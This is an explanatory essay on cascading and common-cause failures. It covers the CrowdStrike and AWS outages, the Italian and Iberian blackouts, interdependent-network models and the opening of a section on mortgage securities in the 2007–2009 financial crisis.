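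CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update that the company sent its customers. New versions of the program went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small data files describing new attack techniques went out without these stages, because they were meant to keep up with attackers.

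CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the program and one of these files. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon introduced a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every test used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value, and nobody noticed the mismatch. The staged release of that version didn't expose the fault either, and the first four sets of instructions that used the template, sent out in March and April, worked normally.

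The file of 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A check on the list's length would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

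CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows machines that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected, nor were any Macs or Linux machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Each machine received the file from CrowdStrike and crashed on its own, whereas Slammer had spread from one victim to another. The propagation ratio λ between machines was therefore zero, and the crashes were almost purely a common-cause failure. As with Slammer, a small share of all machines was enough to cause wide disruption. The machines that crashed belonged disproportionately to organisations that run critical services. According to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), more than half of the 500 largest American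 companies by revenue used CrowdStrike. These companies had installed the software to reduce the risk of an attack, but it also gave them a common weakness.

### Why repair took days

Withdrawing the file did little for machines that already had it. Many crashed each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledges that they could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected version. Somebody had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire. An analyst told CIO Dive that the few people available were overwhelmed because many businesses had cut their on-site support staff or hired contractors who worked remotely.

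This kind of repair takes longer when more machines are down, so the outage's length rose with its size. If each machine takes 15 minutes, a team of 20 technicians can repair 50 machines in under 40 minutes, but 5,000 machines would take the same team more than 60 hours of work. Parametrix found that cloud-based firms generally recovered faster than those with many physical computers. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

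### The loss estimates

The most widely quoted estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion. It comes from Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages and so has an interest in companies taking them seriously. The estimate covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and about a quarter of these companies had disruptions. In its press release, Parametrix (2024) estimates that healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion, and that airlines lost the most per company, at $143 million each.

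Parametrix monitors the service reports of about 6,000 technology companies and feeds them into its own loss model, but it doesn't explain how the model converts a disruption into dollars. Part of the estimate also looks too broad, because Parametrix counts all the Fortune 500 airlines as affected, including Southwest and Alaska. Neither used CrowdStrike, and both cancelled relatively few flights (Koenig, 2024, *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*).

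The two published estimates of insured losses agree fairly well. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of total losses, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, while CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reported. But insured losses are a poor guide to total losses, because large companies bear most of such losses themselves.

The $5.4 billion excludes losses by the affected companies' customers, so it can't be used to calculate an amplification factor like the one for NotPetya. Some evidence suggests that knock-on failures among technology companies were limited. On the day of the outage, 700 of the companies that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. The extra 400 include companies that used CrowdStrike themselves, so knock-on failures can explain only part of the increase.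 Some earlier outages had produced more than 1,000 reports in a day.

Estimates of the total damage can also count the same loss twice. Delta Air Lines told investors that it expected the outage to reduce its revenue by $380 million, mostly through refunds and compensation, and to add $170 million in other costs, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. Much of that money went to stranded passengers, so adding their losses to Delta's in full would exaggerate the damage. A similar question has reached the courts. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

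### Knock-on effects in hospitals and airlines

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on American hospitals from outside their networks. They used a system that was already sending test messages to hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. On 19 July 2024, services at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) stopped responding normally. Of the disrupted services that the address scans detected, 58% recovered within six hours and 8% took more than 48 hours.

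Coincidence can explain only a small part of this. One of the two methods checked the connections hospitals use to share patient records and detected 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. Tully and colleagues judged that 239 of the 1,098 services that failed were directly related to patient care, including those used to access records and scans or monitor unborn babies. They did not measure harm to patients. Nearly all the hospitals in the study used the same brand of records software, so the 34% figure may not apply to hospitals in general.

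An unanswered test message also doesn't show why there was no answer. Some hospitals may have run CrowdStrike themselves, and others may have lost a service that a supplier ran for them, which would be a cascade. In a clearer case of a cascade, several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results, which held up hospitals that depended on them, whether or not those hospitals used CrowdStrike.

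The airlines are a better comparison because several large ones had the same fault on the same morning but recovered at very different speeds. United cancelled nearly 1,500 flights and was almost back to normal by Monday 22 July. Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days. That Monday, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its schedule, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200, according to Fortune (2024).

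Delta told customers that more than half of its computer systems ran on Windows and that staff had to repair them by hand. The system that assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights took the longest to recover. Technicians had it running again by Monday, but it could not keep up with all the changes caused by the cancellations. Crews were in the wrong cities, and every further cancellation displaced more of them. Delays also made crews unavailable. The airline cancelled one passenger's flight after three delays because the pilots had reached their legal limit on working hours.

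Delta had sold more than 90% of its seats that weekend, so it had little room to rebook passengers from cancelled flights. If an airline that is 90% full cancels 30% of its flights, the displaced passengers need seats equal to 27% of its normal capacity, but the free seats on the remaining flights equal only 7%. About one in four displaced passengers can travel that day, and the rest compete for seats the next day.

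Delta and Microsoft disagree about why Delta's crew system failed. Microsoft's lawyer wrote that the system ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM, and not on Windows, and suggested that Delta had not modernised its systems, according to CRN's *Microsoft* coverage of the letter. Delta replied that it had invested billions of dollars in them, according to *Microsoft Blames Delta for Its Struggle to Recover From Global Cyber Outage* (Singh, 2024). Each company had a reason to blame the other. If Microsoft is right, the crew system never had the fault and failed only because other systems had, which is a cascade in the strict sense. If Delta is right, the fault affected the crew system directly, but the backlog still kept it from recovering.

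Southwest's history supports the importance of the crew system. Using different security software protected the airline from CrowdStrike's mistake in 2024, but in December 2022 it had cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days after a winter storm overwhelmed its crew-scheduling software. An airline whose scheduling can't handle a large backlog is vulnerable to anything that grounds enough flights at once. Airlines still face this problem. After officials lifted a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November 2026, Delta warned that it would need time to reset its aircraft and crews, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta resumes departures after FAA ground stop, warns of slow reset* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Delta's chief executive blamed the halt on human error and faulty equipment.

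If United's 1,500 cancellations approximate what the crash alone would have caused at a large airline, this internal cascade multiplied Delta's cancellations nearly fivefold, to 7,000. The estimate is rough, since United also had some knock-on cancellations and Delta may have had more machines to repair. The cascade largely stayed within Delta, which was still cancelling hundreds of flights when the other airlines had nearly returned to normal.

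### How two copies of one program emptied an address record

AWS groups its data centres into regions, the most popular of which is in Northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025). Many customers there and many of AWS's own services use a database called DynamoDB. Their computers find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, which change as machines fail or AWS adds new ones, so AWS updates them automatically.

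AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this automation failed. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and enter the plans in the directory, so the work continues if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the copies, here called A and B, interfered with each other.

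1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied the latest one everywhere.
3. Enactor B then began to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same moment, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
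5. Enactor B deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address in the entry.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, computers looking up DynamoDB's main address in the region stopped getting an answer, although its machines were still in place. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. They identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. By 2:40, customers could connect normally.

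Geer had warned that redundancy can add to the risk from an attacker. Here it added to the risk even without one. The three copies of the Enactor protected AWS against the breakdown of any one of them, but the accident could happen only with two working at the same time.

### Why recovery outlasted the fault

The database was unreachable for just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. Most of the additional time came from a cascade that began with EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers.

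A management program keeps a *lease* on each physical machine, a record that the machine is under its control, and renews it every few minutes. The program can place new virtual servers only on machines with a valid lease. Renewal required DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Existing virtual servers kept running, but customers could not start new ones.

When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that each attempt timed out before it finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this state *congestive collapse*. The same thing can happen in an office that processes 100 applications an hour, each of which is valid for an hour. If 300 arrive together, 200 expire before the clerks reach them. The applicants submit new forms, but these wait behind the expired ones and expire too, so the clerks are fully occupied without processing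 any valid applications.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying other fixes, engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the management program's machines, which emptied the queues. All leases were valid again at 5:28, but the system that connects new virtual servers to the network then had its own backlog.

That delay disrupted AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers and remove any that fail a health check. New servers without a network connection failed the checks even when nothing else was wrong with them. As checks alternated between failure and success, the load balancers repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. An automatic safeguard, meant to contain the failure, spread it by taking more working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching the safeguard off.

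| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What failed | Immediate reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. – 2:40 a.m. | Connections to DynamoDB | Empty directory entry | Common cause for everyone using the entry |
| Until 5:28 a.m. | Starting new virtual servers | Expired leases, then an overloaded queue | Cascade |
| 5:28 – 10:36 a.m. | Network connections of new servers | Backlog of delayed changes | Cascade |
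| 5:30 a.m. – 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers | Health checks on unconnected servers | Cascade |
| 7:04 – 11:27 a.m. | Part of Lambda, which runs programs on demand | Servers lost through failed health checks, with no replacements available | Cascade |

Some customers had problems for even longer. AWS's Redshift database service automatically tried to replace certain machines while no new ones were available, and operators did not finish restoring the affected machines until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

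The failed services were a common cause of disruption for the companies that used them directly, as in Facebook's 2021 outage. The messaging service Signal was out for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The disruption reached Signal's users through Signal's dependence on AWS, so for them it was a cascade.

Converge Digest reported at the time that the outage affected more than 75 AWS services at its peak. That count isn't enough to calculate λ, because many of those services used DynamoDB directly and would have failed even without a cascade. AWS's summary doesn't give customers' losses, so it can't be used to calculate an amplification factor.

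AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 that disrupted other AWS services, so the company already knew this could happen. In 2025, however, it was not prepared for the restart. Like Delta's crew system, the EC2 management program was running again but could not clear the work that had built up while other systems were down. AWS has since said that it will test this recovery process and limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

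### What staged releases and separate regions could have changed

The CrowdStrike outage fits two senses of "multiplicative". Failures coincided, since a main system and its backup could crash together if both ran Falcon on Windows. Losses also multiplied, since the crashed machines had many dependents and were slow to repair. Propagation mattered mainly inside particular organisations such as Delta. In the AWS outage, propagation was a major reason the disruption lasted as long as it did. But the failures spread along a few dependencies and ended once engineers had cleared the queues, and there is no sign that each stage was larger than the last.

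A staged release would have done the most to limit the CrowdStrike outage. The company now sends new content files to a small group of machines first and waits for the results before sending them to more. If that first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. David Weston of Microsoft told SecurityWeek that such practices are "the best tool we have in the toolbox for stopping outages", and that moving security software out of the kernel matters much less.

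Staged releases make most customers wait longer for protection. The delay does the most harm when an attack spreads over a few hours. An hour's delay hardly matters if the attack spreads over days, and even an immediate release would probably come too late against a worm as fast as Slammer, unless CrowdStrike had prepared it beforehand.

Staging also works only if the fault appears during the trial. The faulty Falcon version had gone through a staged release in February without trouble because no file yet used the 21st field. The AWS error depended on an unlikely sequence of delays, so it could have stayed hidden through a trial of almost any length.

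Separate regions limited the AWS outage. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. But some services in other regions depended on Northern Virginia. Some customers in those regions could not sign in to AWS's control website, and some Redshift users in all regions lost access for about an hour and a half because Redshift checked their identity in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned. It was designed to handle no response from the system that holds account data, but that system sent invalid responses, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users.

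The regions also shared the same software, and after the outage AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw. Because the collision depended on chance timing, it was unlikely to happen in two regions on the same night, so running a service in several regions was a good defence. That would not have protected a company that ran Falcon on Windows in every region, because CrowdStrike's file went to all of them within the same 78 minutes.

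## Blackouts and coupled infrastructure: Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

The cascade inside AWS spread between services that one company had built and could repair. Claims about compounding failures usually concern separate industries, such as electricity, telecommunications and transport, that nobody controls as a whole. Electricity is a good place to test these claims because utilities record the minute each power line fails and researchers have built detailed models of how blackouts spread.

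Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds:

- *Physical*: one infrastructure needs what another produces, as a telephone exchange needs electricity.
- *Cyber*: one needs information that another carries, as a grid's control room needs data from its substations.
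- *Geographic*: two stand so close together that one event damages both, as when a flood reaches a power cable and a water main in the same tunnel.
- *Logical*: two affect each other in some other way, often through people's decisions. A bank may stop lending to a utility, for example, after a regulator caps the price of electricity.

A geographic link is a common cause of failure, since the flood reaches the cable and the water main directly. The other kinds of link can carry a cascade. Petit and Lewis (2015) quote the three researchers' distinction between a dependency, which may run one way, and an interdependency, which runs both ways. A hospital depends on a power station that doesn't depend on it, so a failure that spreads from the station to the hospital stops there. When two systems depend on each other, the failure can return to where it started and do more damage.

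Shared software does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Two utilities that run the same control program may fail together even if they exchange nothing. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, that common software and AI models can let failures cascade in ways that purely physical models miss. Their main example is a hypothetical accident at a grid operator, so it shows how such a cascade could happen but not how often one does.

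### Two networks that need each other

On 28 September 2003, nearly all of Italy lost power. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) recounts an explanation that became popular among network researchers, in which grid failures cut power to switches in the communications network, and some substations then failed because they had lost the communications that controlled them. However, the blackout began with overloaded lines in the Swiss Alps, and the sudden loss of Italy's imported power explains much of the collapse even without telecommunications failures. The blackout is therefore better treated as the inspiration for the theory that failures spread between networks than as a test of it.

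*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) turned this loop into a mathematical model. The model has a network of power stations and a network of computers, each wired at random. Every station has one partner computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also stops working if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network.

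1. An accident destroys some of the power stations, and their partner computers stop.
2. The loss breaks the power network into fragments. Stations outside the largest fragment stop, and so do their partners.
3. The communications network has different wiring, so the same losses cut off a different set of computers. Their partner stations stop too.
4. The power network, now thinner, fragments again. The rounds continue until one of them removes nothing.

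Let *k* be the average number of links per node (a station or a computer), *p* the share of nodes that survive the accident, and *P* the share still working at the end. In a single network,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

because a node works if it survives the accident and at least one of its links leads to the part of the network that still works. The term e^(−kP) is the probability that none of them does. In the coupled pair, a node must have such a link in both networks, so the bracket appears twice:

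P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

A single network keeps a working core as long as *pk* is above 1, but the coupled pair needs *pk* above 2.4554. If each node has four links on average, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before the core disappears, whereas the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

The square also makes the collapse abrupt. When *P* is small, the bracket is roughly *kP*, so the right-hand side is about *pkP* for a single network and *pk²P²* for the pair. The single network's core can therefore shrink smoothly to nothing as *pk* falls towards 1. For the pair, halving *P* cuts the right-hand side to a quarter, so a small core cannot support itself. With four links per node, the pair's working share never settles between about 31% and zero. If the accident destroys 38% of the nodes, 37% are still working at the end, but if it destroys 40%, none are. A single network that lost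 40% of its nodes would keep 53% working.

Working through the rounds for the 40% case shows how misleading the middle of such a cascade can be.

| Round | Share of nodes still working | Lost in this round |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 43.4% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 22.1% | 2.6% |
| 14 | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| 15 | 0% | 11.4% |

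Up to the eighth round, the cascade seems to be dying out. The losses then grow again because the remaining network is so sparse that each further loss cuts off more of it. A fixed λ can't describe this, since the effective ratio is below 1 in the middle of the cascade and above 1 at the end.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected hubs, which usually help a single network withstand random failures, make a coupled pair of networks more vulnerable to them. A random failure is unlikely to hit a hub directly, but in a coupled pair the hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it stops working if that node fails.

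This is stronger theoretical support for compounding across infrastructures than the cross-links in the branching model, because a slightly larger accident can destroy both networks completely. But the result depends on the assumption that every node fails as soon as its partner does. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later account with almost the same title, also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. If enough nodes can work alone, for instance on batteries, a small core can support itself again and the collapse becomes gradual. The number of nodes with such a backup depends on the equipment and can't be derived from the model.

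### What happens when the models include electricity

The model also assumes that damage depends on which nodes can still reach one another. But in a real power grid, when a line fails, its current shifts at once to every parallel route and may overload a distant line while leaving the neighbouring lines unharmed.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how well a map of the network predicts blackout size. They simulated accidents and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern American grid and in a standard test grid. For each simulation, they used the map to calculate how many generators the average node could no longer reach, and a simplified electrical model to calculate the size of the blackout. The correlation between the two was 0.48 across all the simulations and 0.21 for random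 failures. The map-based measure therefore explains less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size.

An earlier study based on such maps had concluded that attacks on lightly used nodes could do disproportionate damage, and it drew attention from governments and the press. In Hines and colleagues' simulations, removing ten lightly used nodes cut off an average of 5% of demand, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten busiest. But the maps could also understate the risk, since many disturbances that barely reduced the connections to generators led to very large blackouts. This criticism is a reason to distrust a precise threshold such as 2.4554 for a real grid, though it doesn't show that real grids are safer than in the model.

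Outage records confirm that failures often spread beyond neighbouring lines. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, traced 1,098 spreading cascades in the 14 years of utility records used to estimate λ at 0.28. From one generation of failures to the next, 17% of the steps went to a neighbouring line, 23% were repeat failures of the same line, and 60% went further. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of network and an eighth covered more than 400, so a gap in the network around the first failure would often not have stopped the spread.

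Coupling can also help. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) used a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand, representing electrical load, fall at random on the nodes of two networks. A node with too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. A few links between the networks make each one safer, because the other can absorb some of its excess. When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a network fell by about 70%.

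With still more links, the risk rose again. The neighbouring network could pass on its own cascades more easily, and each link added capacity, which let more load build up before anything toppled. An intermediate amount of coupling was therefore safest for each network, but the largest cascades across both networks together kept growing as links were added. Two operators who each sensibly link to the other for protection may therefore make a joint disaster worse. If the networks differ in capacity or load, at most one of them can have the amount of coupling that is safest for it.

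In the sandpile model, a toppling node passes its load only to its neighbours, so Hines and colleagues' objection applies here too. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, came closer to the real case. They coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communications network and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. First they applied Buldyrev and colleagues' rules, under which the system was safest with no coupling. Then they calculated the actual flows of power and had the communications network report overloaded lines to a control centre and carry back instructions to reduce supply or demand before the lines failed.

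| Assumption about the coupling | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| A node in either network fails with its partner (Buldyrev and colleagues' rules) | More vulnerable |
| Communications have perfect backup power | Less vulnerable |
| Communications may fail where the grid has cut off consumers | Less vulnerable |
| Generators and consumers lose power at once when communications fail | More vulnerable |

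In the version in the third row, a power failure can disable communications and so weaken control of the grid, as in the story about Italy. Coupling still reduced the risk, because the ability to stop a cascade lowered it more than the extra path for failures raised it. Korkali and colleagues consider the version in the last row unrealistic, because engineers design grids to keep running when communications fail.

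That is a fair reply to the claim that coupling always makes cascades worse, but it doesn't settle the matter for automated systems in general. In these simulations, the first failures strike nodes at random, and the control centre always gives sensible instructions. No version of the model includes a flaw in the control software itself, which would send bad instructions through the same connections to everywhere at once.

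### How far recorded failures travel

Most cascades on a real grid die out quickly, as the average λ of 0.28 suggests, but the longer a cascade lasts, the more likely it is to continue. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, used the same records and found that the share of cascades with exactly *k* generations is proportional to 1/*k*^3.02. From this formula, the chance that a cascade continues is 17% after the first generation, 38% after the second, 52% after the third and 61% after the fourth.

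This makes long cascades much more likely. If the chance of continuing stayed at 17%, about one cascade in 11 million would reach ten generations. Under Dobson's formula, about one in 200 does, and during storms about one in 27. Estimates of how often rare disasters occur can therefore be far too low if they rely on one average ratio.

One explanation is that each failure weakens the grid, so the next does more harm, as in the last rounds of the coupled model. Another is that the records mix easy days with difficult ones. If a cascade has a small, constant chance of continuing on most days and a large one on a few, the cascades that reach a fifth generation will mostly come from the difficult days. The measured chance of continuing then rises in later generations, even though no individual cascade becomes more likely to continue. Storms alone don't explain the pattern, which is almost the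 same without them, but heavy demand or maintenance work could have a similar effect.

These records cover a single industry. Evidence on failures that spread between industries comes mainly from news reports. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) drew on a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions around the world. The same group's *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009) concluded that fewer sectors start cascades than many models assume, and that the press hardly ever reported failures travelling back and forth between sectors. The lack of such reports fits poorly with the coupled-network model, in which this back-and-forth causes the damage. It also contrasts with the official view, examined in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*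 (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), that cascades across infrastructures are potentially catastrophic and increasingly likely.

The database probably understates how many steps failures travel, because it relies on news reports. Journalists cover a blackout and the trains it stops, but they seldom find out whether a late train kept a repair crew from a telephone exchange. They are also more likely to report a public disruption than the many occasions when a backup generator prevented one, which would lead the database to overstate how often failures spread.

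### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025, a total blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal cut power to between 50 and 60 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind. The voltage rose too high, whereas in most large blackouts lines carry too much current or generators supply too little power.

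Operators control voltage largely through *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. Long power lines produce it when they carry little current. Many generators absorb it, as do *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose.

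Power flows started to oscillate about half an hour before the collapse. Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports and switched on additional lines. This stopped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

The timing of what followed comes from *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the ENTSO-E Expert Panel's briefing on the official investigation, and *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed account of the full report.

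| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
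| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops |

The ordinary lines to other countries were lost 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction in output before the first disconnection removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. The generation near Granada was absorbing another 165 MVAr when its transformer disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage at the remaining plants, whose automatic protection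 then disconnected them as well.

Disconnecting protected each plant's equipment from damage but raised the grid's voltage further, because the plants that left had also been holding it down. Some disconnected sooner than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Spain also operated its main grid with almost no margin. It permitted up to 435 kilovolts (kV), compared with 420 in most of Europe, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Near Granada, the voltage on the main grid was just 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected. Protective devices often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be much closer to its limit, and operators watching the main grid may not see this.

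The three large disconnections were 355, 727 and then 928 MW. If the first entirely caused the other two, the amplification factor up to that point was about 5.7. That is probably too high, because voltage was already rising and some of the later plants might have disconnected anyway. Still, this is one of the few recorded cases in which each stage was larger than the one before.

The failure in Spain combined a common weakness with a cascade. The same rule made many plants respond to falling output in the same unhelpful way, as shared software would, and the grid carried the effects from one plant to the next. Portugal lost power because its grid was tied to Spain's, even though none of its generators had disconnected by 12:33:18 and its grid had a stricter voltage limit.

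Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed a combination of circumstances that went far beyond the *N-1 criterion*, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one component. This conclusion favors Red Eléctrica, which was responsible for running the grid, but the criterion does make no allowance for one cause that affects dozens of plants. The expert panel, which did not assign blame, also found many interacting causes. Some lay with generating companies. For example, conventional power stations had often absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Others lay with the operator, whose staff still had to connect shunt reactors by hand.

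At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest could have lowered the voltage, but the operators needed time to decide and act. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have helped. This complicates the premise that automation makes failures worse by removing human delay. The plants' automatic protection did spread the failure quickly, but the panel's recommendations include more automation, with reactors that connect automatically and generators that adjust to the voltage.

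The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade, whereas more heavy spinning generators would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe. Wind and solar plants can also control voltage, but Spain's rules did not require them to. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, rejects the popular but poorly supported explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy, as well as the idea that the grid had too few spinning generators to steady it.

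### What stopped it, and how long the repair took

Spain and Portugal both had emergency plans that automatically cut off consumers when generators failed. The plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for a shortage of power. Cutting off consumers corrects a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise an already high voltage further.

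Automatic disconnection did stop the failure at the border. When Spain and France fell out of step, protective devices opened the lines between them. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits such devices with preventing the loss of synchronism from reaching deeper into Europe. A small area of south-western France had brief disruptions, and the rest of the continent had no significant disturbance. Opening the border lines removed the path by which the instability would have spread, whereas the disconnections inside Spain removed plants that the grid needed to stay stable. This kind of containment protects only the networks outside the disconnected area.

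Restoration took far longer than the collapse. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., nearly 12 hours later, and Spain's at about 4 a.m., after some 15 and a half hours. Restarting a dead grid requires power stations that can start without outside electricity. Several attempts to restart the grid this way failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring power to those regions from neighbouring ones. Lines from France and Morocco helped to restart Spain's grid, and a line from Spain later helped to restart Portugal's, so the connections that had exposed Portugal to the failure also shortened its recovery.

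The blackout disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. Most of these failures ran one way, from electricity to its users, but one fed back into the power system, as in the story about Italy. Voice communications failed at some local grid companies and power stations, which slowed efforts to restore power, although the national operators' own systems kept working. The collapse was already complete by then, so the communications failures prolonged the blackout but didn't spread it. The panel recommends that grid operators and important power stations have communications that can run for at least 24 hours without the grid or the public telephone network.

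## Mortgage securities and bank networks in the crisis of 2007 to 2009

In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, losses spread through prices and debts over many months, whereas the Iberian blackout spread through power lines in seconds. The crisis began with American *subprime* mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records. Lenders made about $600 billion of these loans in 2006, up from $97 billion in 1996, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008). When house prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, and far more borrowers defaulted than investors had expected. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression followed.

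Falling house prices were a common cause of losses for everyone who had invested in these mortgages. The three main rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to default, all used the same kind of model to estimate the risk, and all underestimated it. The losses then set off a cascade among banks, although little of it seems to have spread through the most obvious route, the debts that banks owe one another.

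### How bankers made safe securities from risky loans

Bankers pooled large numbers of loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided these claims into *tranches*, ranked by the order in which they take losses. Junior tranches absorb the first defaults, and senior tranches lose money only after the junior ones have lost all their value. A pool divided in this way is a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO. Around 2007, about 60% of such products worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

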